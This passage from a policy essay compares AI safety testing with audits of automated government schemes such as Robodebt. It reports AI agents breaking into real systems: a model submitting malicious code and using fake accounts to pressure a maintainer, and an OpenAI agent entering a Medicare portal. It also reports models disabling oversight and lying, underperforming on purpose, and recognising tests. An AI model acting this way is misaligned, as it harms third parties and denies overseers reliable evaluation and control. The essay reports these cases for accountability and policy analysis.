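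- The machines lacked the most recent security patches.
- A fault in a router let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in real companies.

Most of these made the task easier, though the absence of neglected old machines probably made it harder. The lack of defenders may matter most. The security company Irregular had evaluated GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51. If evasion here means avoiding detection, the model had barely improved at the skill that a network without defenders does not test. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully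 hardened targets.

The conditions cannot explain the difference between the models, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and never got in. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that capability has risen quickly, but weaker evidence of what a model could do to a well-guarded bank.

The International AI Safety Report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, is now partly out of date. It said that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and could not sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. GPT-6 Astra has since worked without human help for almost two days at a time on a problem that AISI's staff expected to be too hard for it. This removes one of the report's main reasons for reassurance, although it does not show that a system could keep running while people tried to shut it down.

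Progress has been less complete in AI research, where automation could speed up everything else. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Warning signs in tests and incidents

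Many of the early warning signs came from staged experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A sceptic can fairly object that the researchers' instructions and test design prompted this behaviour.

That reply does not cover an incident in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure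 the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) called the incident serious but found it caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, most of them from tests and training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to somebody else's real system. That is about one transcript in 120 million, compared with the 21 per cent of runs that went wrong in the AISI test. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because AISI's runs were hacking exercises with an open internet connection, while most of the transcripts in Anthropic's search probably came from models with no route to a real system. Outside the laboratory, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal in June.

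A more forgiving explanation is that the models believed they were in a simulation. In the four cases Anthropic found, its models had been told they were. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the July evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, if they asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results.

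Newer models have behaved better. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested when they investigated the July incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If better training explains the improvement, misalignment looks more like an engineering problem that developers can solve. That would encourage sceptics, provided the models behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

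### What happens when models recognise a test

AISI also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5. The model considered whether it might be being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技.

Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times and it suspects a test in 960 of them. It behaves well in all of those runs but breaks the rules in half of the other 40. The evaluators would see 20 violations and report a rate of 2 per cent. In real work, where the model had no reason to suspect a test, the rate could be 50 per cent. A model that behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test could also produce the 2 per cent, so the evaluators could not tell from the result which kind of model they had.

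Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the model in this example. A model may consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, and it may act the same way in either case. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that this has not been measured. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity, it found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic offered little estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum describes the two explanations as better training and awareness of being evaluated.

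Test awareness mainly weakens good behaviour as evidence of safety. Bad behaviour is still informative, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Success in a capability test is also still informative, because a model cannot fake the ability to break into Zero Energy. Failure is less reliable evidence, because models may underperform deliberately. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

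Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, examine a model's internal activity, or monitor it during real work. Monitoring is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that harm from misalignment is unlikely, but lists among the limits of its argument the possibility that a model recognises a test without evaluators detecting it.

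### Acting before there is proof

Critics object that the premise about timing seems to make evidence irrelevant. If the lack of a disaster is no reason to relax, they ask, what finding would be? This is a strong objection to bans and licences, which are expensive if the danger never arrives, but a weaker one to testing, which can produce reassuring results. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, officials learned something useful about that model's limits.

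Governments also need time to set up testing. Australia took eighteen months to go from promising an institute to announcing one. On AISI's networks, models went from beating a weakly defended target to a hardened one in about seven months. A government that began hiring after the second result would probably miss several generations of models before it could test one. This is a good reason to have testing capacity ready, but it does not determine how much of a small institute's budget should go to it.

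### What only governments can test

The premise about secret knowledge applies to only some of the work. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would help an attacker, an evaluator may need to know which details are missing from public sources, and governments keep those details secret. Cyber testing depends much less on secrets. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a private security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Irregular and METR, which are not part of any government, test frontier models.

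Independence is a better argument for public testing in fields like this. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation before publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions, but outsiders would have more reason for confidence if the company had never held that power. A government institute solves only part of the problem, since it also needs companies to let it test their models.

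### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known sceptical account is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and from the slow adoption of those products. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Organisations adopt technology most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, so a large rise in test scores does not bring an equally large change in what AI does in hospitals or power stations.

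Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change things in the world. People can limit the power of a very capable system by restricting its permissions, monitoring and auditing it, and building in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. A disaster caused by misalignment would usually require people to give enormous power to a system that had not first proved reliable in less important jobs, and companies have commercial reasons not to do that.

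They argue that preventing misuse requires defences outside the model. A model that writes a polite email has no information about whether the user will send it to a colleague or a fraud victim, but an email filter may catch the fraud. They would rather governments make society more resilient than restrict access to powerful models. They also think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events or tested theory to base them on.

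Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that they do not dismiss the other side's concerns. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI overtaking people within a few years. The two groups agreed that alignment remained unsolved, that governments should build the capacity to follow what AI companies are doing, and that AI would stop being a normal technology if a far more general and capable kind arrived soon. Narayanan then served as a senior adviser on the 2026 International AI Safety Report and Kapoor as one of its writers, although the report does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor. Even prominent sceptics therefore support a government body that tests frontier models. They differ from the safety-focused camp over how likely disaster is and how far to restrict the technology.

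### Which objections survive the 2026 results

Agents can now stay on track through some long tasks, and they have misbehaved without a researcher scripting it, so two of the sceptics' objections no longer hold. The year's incidents also weaken the idea that people decide how much power a system gets, because people may decide sensibly what an AI system should be able to reach and still get the settings wrong. In the four cases that Anthropic found, a misconfiguration had connected models to the internet when the testers thought the models were isolated. In Zero Energy, a router fault gave the models a shortcut that AISI did not know about.

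The argument about slow adoption has held up better, though the delay now looks more like months than decades. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

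Sceptics are also still right that a model's capability in a test does not establish how likely a disaster is. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, but a catastrophe would require somebody who wanted to cause mass harm, and NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. The attacker would also have to get a model to cooperate, get past the target's defenders, and do damage that nobody could repair in time.

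Safeguards make the second of these harder but do not rule it out. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, a person who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The real chance may be lower because OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts risky users. But the attackers that the NCSC described often used cheap open models, whose safeguards are easier to remove.

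No one has good figures for most of the other steps. AISI measured what the models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. For biological weapons, where the possible loss is greatest, the published evidence is mainly about knowledge, and little of it covers whether someone with that knowledge could carry out an attack.

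## Describing who decided, and the objection to talk of autonomous AI

An official needs to describe what causes each kind of risk before she can compare them, and her description affects who gets the job of preventing the next failure. If an algorithm caused Robodebt's false debts, the remedy might be a better algorithm, which a technical institute could sensibly be asked to provide, but if ministers and senior officials were to blame, the remedy has more to do with law and audit. Some harm-focused critics think governments keep misdescribing the cause by talking about autonomous AI instead of the people responsible for it.

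The argument intensified in September 2026, when the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, also ran Robodebt under an earlier name. The critique can therefore be tested on two very different failures at one agency, since Robodebt's computer followed officials' instructions exactly and OpenAI's agent did something nobody had told it to do.

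### How the critique works

The critique starts with who or what is described as acting, and two accounts make the software the main actor. Grattan (2026), in *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case*, reported that one man in the government had called the Medicare incident a real-life example of a science fiction scenario. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, the researcher Cory Alpert wrote that a frontier model had hacked a government's servers "of its own volition".

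A sentence like "An AI agent hacked Medicare" can be true and still leave out most of what an investigator would want to know. It doesn't identify who chose the agent's goal, the data it could use and the permissions it had, or who decided what to do once the company found out.

Blaming software has no consequences for anyone, because software cannot pay compensation, lose its job or give evidence to a royal commission. If the public insists on a human culprit, blame will most likely fall on whoever was working closest to the system when it failed, often someone quite junior.

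The last step in the argument is that people who blame software will also look for the solution in software, such as a better-trained model or a stronger filter. That leaves the officials and companies who made the decisions with the same powers and incentives. Some critics consider an institute that studies loss of control to be a remedy of this kind.

Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because a headline may leave out OpenAI without making any reader think OpenAI is innocent, and a reader who blames the software may still want the company to pay.

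### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained how blame reaches junior staff. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash and absorbs the force, so that the people inside are less badly hurt. Elish argued that a human operator can do the same job for an automated system. When the system fails, the person nearest the machine takes the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

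One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and made things worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. In both cases the designers had left people responsible for rare emergencies, but automation had left those people without the information or practice to handle them.

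An agency can create a moral crumple zone by adding human review to an automated system. Suppose an official has to approve 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. She has 2.4 minutes for each, including the time to open the file. If one of the decisions is badly wrong, the record will contain her name and approval, but probably not the name of the manager who set the quota.

Robodebt largely removed caseworkers from the process, so welfare recipients became the people closest to the automated system. They had no say in how the department calculated their debts, but they had to find the payslips that would correct any errors. If they couldn't, a false debt could look like the result of their own failure to respond. Elish wrote about operators, but her idea also fits these recipients.

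### Was Robodebt a misaligned algorithm?

Crikey published a clear example of the autonomy-centred framing in July 2023, days before the royal commission reported. The article described Robodebt as what can happen when AI ambitions are "misaligned", and said the algorithm had made a series of decisions without human supervision. One of its recommendations was that governments invest in AI alignment.

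Anton van den Hengel, the AI researcher who gave evidence to the Senate inquiry, rejects this reading. "It was just computers," he told LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales. He says that automation amplifies human decisions, and that the department used computers to apply a very bad one at scale.

Van den Hengel is right about the technology. Robodebt averaged people's income because officials had chosen that method. The method conflicted with the law, but the computer carried it out as instructed, so there was nothing for alignment research to correct.

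Ministers and officials had warnings about that conflict and the need for new legislation before the scheme began. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed cabinet to be misled by taking the proposal forward without asking why the advice on legislation had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. Later, the department kept averaging despite losing appeals, and a senior official misled the Ombudsman. It is hard to describe this as an algorithm escaping supervision, because the supervisors had the relevant advice and carried on.

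Even so, the Crikey article fits the critique poorly, because it uses the language of autonomous AI without excusing anyone. It states that responsibility "ultimately lies at the top" and that the people who knew and did not act must own the decision. The problem is the remedy, since a government that funded alignment research in 2015 would still have sent the letters.

Saying that "computers only did what people told them" can also leave out too much. Bill Browne, in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, wrote that humans decided on Robodebt but automated data-matching "made it possible". Without that automation, the department could not have pursued hundreds of thousands of people. An account of who was responsible should include both the decision to use an unlawful method and the decision to remove the practical limit on its use.

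### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent obtained public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later said the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

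The main events were:

- **18 June:** the agent enters the portal.
- **11 August:** OpenAI discovers the entry while reviewing old test and training records.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox.
- **11 September:** Services Australia's security staff see the email.
- **15 September:** they confirm that the portal has a weakness.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident.
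- **23 September:** the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discloses it in New York.
- **29 September:** OpenAI apologises.

The dates of the entry and its discovery are each a day later in Australian time. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the entry and another 30 to tell the government, according to Stone (2026) in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*.

The review that uncovered the entry began after OpenAI agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in a separate incident in July. OpenAI said it waited to notify Australia because it wanted to give a full account. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

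OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government than an inbox for security tips from the public. Emails released by the industry department (DISR, 2026) show that an OpenAI representative wrote directly to government staff in December 2025 about a forthcoming announcement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and another senior executive met Australian officials on 14 September. Neither executive appears to have mentioned the incident, according to *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026). Marles has said that he does not know what Altman knew at the time. On 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misalignment, along with several other incidents, but did not include the Australian one.

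The email used the wording that critics object to, describing a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had "identified". A tired analyst could have read it as a tip about a flaw, when the company was reporting that its own software had entered the server without permission.

The agency made decisions too. Its staff checked the inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message. They notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. The first technical discussion with OpenAI came a week later. Martin (2026) reports in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that some researchers doubt the incident was a hack in the ordinary sense, because of how the agency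 had set up the portal.

### The decisions in each case

The table lists the human decisions in both cases, with what each decision-maker knew or could have found out.

| Case | Decision | Person or office | What they knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Treat averaged income as proof of a debt | Department of Human Services | Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law |
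| Robodebt | Take a proposal to cabinet that did not mention averaging | Social services minister and senior officials | A briefing a month earlier had said the law would need to change |
| Robodebt | Make recipients disprove the debt | Department of Human Services | Many people would not have payslips from five years before |
| Robodebt | Mislead the Ombudsman in 2017 | A senior official | The official did so intentionally |
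| Robodebt | Restart the scheme after the 2017 pause | Department of Human Services | Complaints were widespread, and government lawyers had questioned averaging in 2014 |
| Robodebt | Keep averaging after losing appeals | Department of Human Services | The tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method |
| Robodebt | Stop raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019 | The government | The Solicitor-General had advised two months earlier that aspects of it were unlawful |
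| Medicare portal | Run an agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards | OpenAI | Employees had reportedly warned that the company was not monitoring tests well enough |
| Medicare portal | Rely on monitoring that raised no alarm | OpenAI | The company says its current monitoring would have detected the entry |
| Medicare portal | Leave the portal open to this kind of entry | Services Australia | Staff confirmed the weakness within five days of the email, so an earlier check might have found it |
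| Medicare portal | Wait 30 days to notify the government | OpenAI | It had known about the entry since 11 August |
| Medicare portal | Send the notice to a public inbox | OpenAI | It already had direct contacts in government |
| Medicare portal | Check that inbox once a day | Services Australia | A security warning could be urgent |
| Medicare portal | Take nine days to inform the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | Services Australia, perhaps with others it had told | Staff had confirmed the weakness by the fifth day |
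| Medicare portal | Disclose the incident to the public | Prime minister | His office had known for about four days |

People made every important choice in the Robodebt case, and most of them had the relevant warning at the time. The Medicare case involved just as many human decisions, including that of somebody at OpenAI to give the agent a research task and internet access. But the agent then entered a server without permission, and nobody is known to have chosen that step.

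### What the critics say about the Medicare incident

Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objects to the word "rogue" because it implies that an agent independently decided to do something its owner had prohibited. Higgins found no sign that OpenAI had prohibited the agents' behaviour, although it was unexpected. Higgins argues that OpenAI could easily have told its agents to find the information without entering private servers, and that calling them rogue excuses the company. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) similarly argues that agents act within parameters people set, and that people must set them correctly.

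Higgins also suggests that OpenAI left out the instruction because it wanted to see whether the agents would hack. There is little evidence for this. Companies do sometimes try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, but OpenAI described this test as an attempt to look up statistics. OpenAI could simply have forgotten to forbid hacking, or assumed it didn't need to.

Telling an agent to stay within limits, the "easy" solution, is also less reliable than it sounds. Alpert describes Anthropic agents that kept attacking external systems for hours after the company's own logs showed that the target was outside the bounds of the agents' instructions. Such instructions are clearly worth giving, but a company would still need to check whether the agent followed them.

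The economist John Quiggin put the argument about responsibility in practical terms in a Guardian column on 2 October. The version on his own site, *We don't need to panic about AI* (Quiggin, 2026), compares the incident to recent failures by two Australian phone companies that left many people unable to reach emergency services. Nobody blamed the computers for those failures. In the 1960s people often said that "the computer made a mistake", but they gradually learned to look for the bad data or the badly written program. Quiggin wants people to treat AI agents the same way.

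His remedy is to make whoever was at fault pay for the damage. If a prompt leads to a breach, that is either the person who wrote it or the company that made the software. Where nobody can tell which, he would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from either. Suppose a hospital loses A$2 million when a contractor's agent deletes its records, and the contractor and the developer blame each other. The hospital could recover all A$2 million from the developer, which could then try to get a share back from the contractor. The hospital would not have to prove what had gone wrong inside the model. Quiggin expects companies that face such bills to ask what could go wrong before they let an agent run.

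Liability would suit many ordinary incidents, if someone can put a price on the loss. Stone asked how much staff time the Medicare investigation had taken and what other work had to wait, but nobody could tell him. A claim for damages would need those figures. Liability is also a weak restraint when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, as it might in a catastrophe.

Browne is more worried about governments that use AI as an excuse. In Tasmania, the treasury questioned the job numbers a developer had claimed for a luxury hotel. Other officials said they had deemed the numbers "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, though it is unclear how a chatbot could have done that analysis. The officials could cite the software instead of giving a reason, and no test for loss of control would have detected the problem.

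### Replies to the critics

One reply is that the developers did not intend what happened. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its models "took actions we did not intend". No published evidence contradicts this, and it matters if the question is whether the company attacked Australia on purpose. Van den Hengel's claim that the risks of AI come from human intent explains Robodebt well but this case much less well.

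It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could have foreseen the entry. Before July, the company had not yet dealt with the Hugging Face breach, which prompted its wider review. But Stone cites reports that employees had complained about poor monitoring months before that breach. Hashim reports that researchers at the nonprofit Transluce later found evidence that OpenAI agents had been trying to get into websites since early March. The evidence was in the company's records, but by October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

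OpenAI cannot cite a lack of foresight to defend what it did after 11 August. By then it knew about the entry, and its staff decided when to write and to whom. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the entry without OpenAI's email. That makes the delay more serious, because the agency could not protect itself in the meantime.

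Another reply is that a system can act unexpectedly while its owner remains fully responsible. A farmer may not know that her bull is about to break into a neighbour's field, or be able to find out afterwards why it did, but she may still have to pay for the crops. Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University applied the same principle to the Medicare case, telling Hall in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that OpenAI should be held responsible even if the intent was unclear.

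If this is right, "the agent did something nobody chose" and "OpenAI must answer for it" can both be true, and much of the disagreement about wording goes away. In this case, talk of an autonomous agent did not protect OpenAI from blame. Hashim, who writes about AI from a safety-focused point of view, describes agents hacking autonomously, yet he directs nearly all his criticism at OpenAI for failing to control, detect and disclose what they did. Albanese also made the agent the subject of his sentences, but he told reporters there would be legal consequences and complained to Altman directly.

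The critics still have a point about which decisions get attention. Most of the anger, and much of OpenAI's apology, concerned the late and badly addressed notice. There was less discussion of who had approved an agent with internet access and reduced safeguards, and why. A company may find it easier to apologise for slow communication than for how it runs its research.

The strongest objection to a purely human account is that some faults recur under different, reasonably careful operators. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving misaligned agents. Anthropic and Google have had similar incidents, and so has the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff specialise in this kind of risk, so one company repeating a careless error can't explain them all. When researchers recreated the institute's July test with other companies' models, keeping the human decisions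 about the test much the same, those models showed the same behaviour as Anthropic's Mythos 5, but less strongly. Since the strength of the behaviour changed with the model, the model must be part of the explanation.

Critics can answer that people also trained the model, so human decisions still explain everything. In a sense they do, but nobody at these companies seems to have chosen this property, and nobody could have found it by reading through the training decisions. Quiggin concedes that it is impossible to inspect the hundreds of billions of parameters in a large model and work out why an agent acted as it did. He takes this as a reason to give up many of the features that make agents useful, such as logging in to sites. It is also a good reason for somebody to test agents before they are released. OpenAI has moved some way towards his position by blocking live internet access in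 the research environments concerned and giving agents stored copies of web pages.

Alpert gives a different reason for mentioning the agent. If a Russian or Chinese organisation had entered the portal, Australia would have assumed the intrusion was deliberate. A government that makes the same assumption about an agent could mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate, so the most important fact in the report may be that no one ordered the intrusion. But Alpert goes too far in describing a future crisis in which nobody has made the decision. Even if nobody decided on the intrusion itself, people will have decided what the agent could reach and who was watching it.

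### A check for descriptions of AI failures

An official who reads or writes an account of an AI failure can check it by asking, for each important step, what the decision was, which person or office made it, and what they could have known at the time. The sentence "an AI agent breached a Medicare portal" fails on all of these. A better version would be:

> In June 2026 OpenAI ran an agent with internet access and without its usual safeguards, although staff had reportedly warned about poor monitoring. The agent entered a Medicare portal without permission. OpenAI found out in August and waited 30 days to tell the government.

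The agent is still there, as the subject of the one sentence that describes what it did.

The person or office named should be the one with the power to choose differently. Otherwise the check will produce another moral crumple zone, and an inquiry might settle on the researcher who typed the question about medicines or the analyst who opened the inbox. For government decisions, administrative law offers some help. According to New South Wales Ombudsman guidance summarised by LSJ, only a legal person can carry out a statutory function, and a discretionary decision needs genuine and active human decision-making. An official who approves 200 files a day may not meet that standard, in which case the person to name is whoever set her workload.

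A record of what people could have known should say when they could have known it, because almost any failure looks obvious afterwards. The department had legal advice before Robodebt began, so it can't claim that the problem was clear only in hindsight. What OpenAI could have known is less clear for June than for August. Some entries will have to read "unknown". It is not public who at OpenAI approved the test or what Altman knew when he met Marles, and the company holds most of the records that would settle these questions. An inquiry can use the "unknown" entries to decide which documents to demand.

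Sometimes the check will show that everyone involved acted with reasonable care, given the information they had, and the failure still happened. That would be a reason to study the system itself and find out whether the failure recurs when someone else runs it.

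## Weighing a risk with a record against one without

Even when officials know who caused past failures, they still have to compare those failures with a disaster that has not happened. The usual starting point is expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year and would kill 500 people, its expected loss for the year is five lives.

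Expected loss alone is a poor guide to what a public body should work on, because some large dangers are beyond its reach. A small AI institute could do nothing about an asteroid. What matters is the loss that its own work would prevent:

> prevented loss per year = yearly probability × size of the loss × share of the risk that the work removes

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill one million people has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If a small institute's testing of frontier models cuts that chance by a thousandth, from 0.1 per cent to 0.0999 per cent, it prevents one expected death a year.

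The institute could audit agencies' automated systems instead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a scheme that wrongs 400,000 people, slightly fewer than the number who received a debt based on income averaging under Robodebt. On average, 40,000 people a year would be wronged. If audits cut the chance by a quarter, to 7.5 per cent, they would spare an average of 10,000 people a year.

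To compare one life with 10,000 people wronged, the official has to decide for herself how many people wronged would be as bad as one death. Suppose she chooses 1,000. (At A$4,000 each, about the average Robodebt claim, that would value a life at A$4 million.) By that measure, audits prevent the equivalent of 10 deaths a year, and testing prevents one.

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before testing caught up.

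| Input | Starting figure | Ranking flips at |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 1 million | 10 million |
| Share of the catastrophe risk that testing removes | 0.1% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of a scheme like Robodebt | 10% | 1% |
| People the scheme wrongs | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of the scheme risk that audits remove | 25% | 2.5% |
| Number of people wronged that is as bad as one death | 1,000 | 10,000 |

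A tenfold change in any one input is enough to change which option is better, and smaller changes in several inputs can have the same effect because they multiply. If the catastrophe is four times as likely as assumed and testing is three times as effective, testing prevents 12 deaths a year and becomes the better choice.

### How weak the inputs are

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains some of the most useful forecasts. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with very good records at prediction) estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and remains an assistant to human workers, and at 5 per cent if it can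 match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

Those forecasts come to roughly 0.04 and 0.2 per cent a year over about 24 years, one below and one above the invented 0.1 per cent. But a tenth of the world is more than 800 million people. An institute that removed a thousandth of this risk would prevent 320 deaths a year in the slow case and 1,600 in the rapid one. In the slow case, testing would do more good than audits even if it removed only one part in 32,000 of the risk.

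That result depends on whose lives the official counts. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of Australia's population of about 28 million, the same institute would save 1.1 Australian lives a year in the slow case and 5.6 in the rapid one. Audits, which mostly protect people in Australia, would again be the better choice. An institute that belongs to an international network has some reason to count foreign lives too, but its ministers may disagree.

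Individual estimates also vary widely around the medians. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 per cent, their mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A self-selected audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50 per cent on a very similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

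Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, so they should not be treated as a new consensus.

Knowing which expert to trust would not remove all the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

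Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined and what action is assumed. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts thought 18 of the risks were each more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. The number fell to five with pragmatic measures.

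If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does US$100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than one in four, even though their threshold for deaths is far lower than the other panel's. The two panels answered different questions, and the 18 risks overlap, but an official's view of the danger would depend heavily on which panel's estimates they read.

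The probability of another Robodebt is no more certain. If Australia has had one such scheme in ten years and the yearly rate is constant, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one scheme in 400 years to more than one every two years. The ranking flips at 1 per cent a year, which is well inside that interval.

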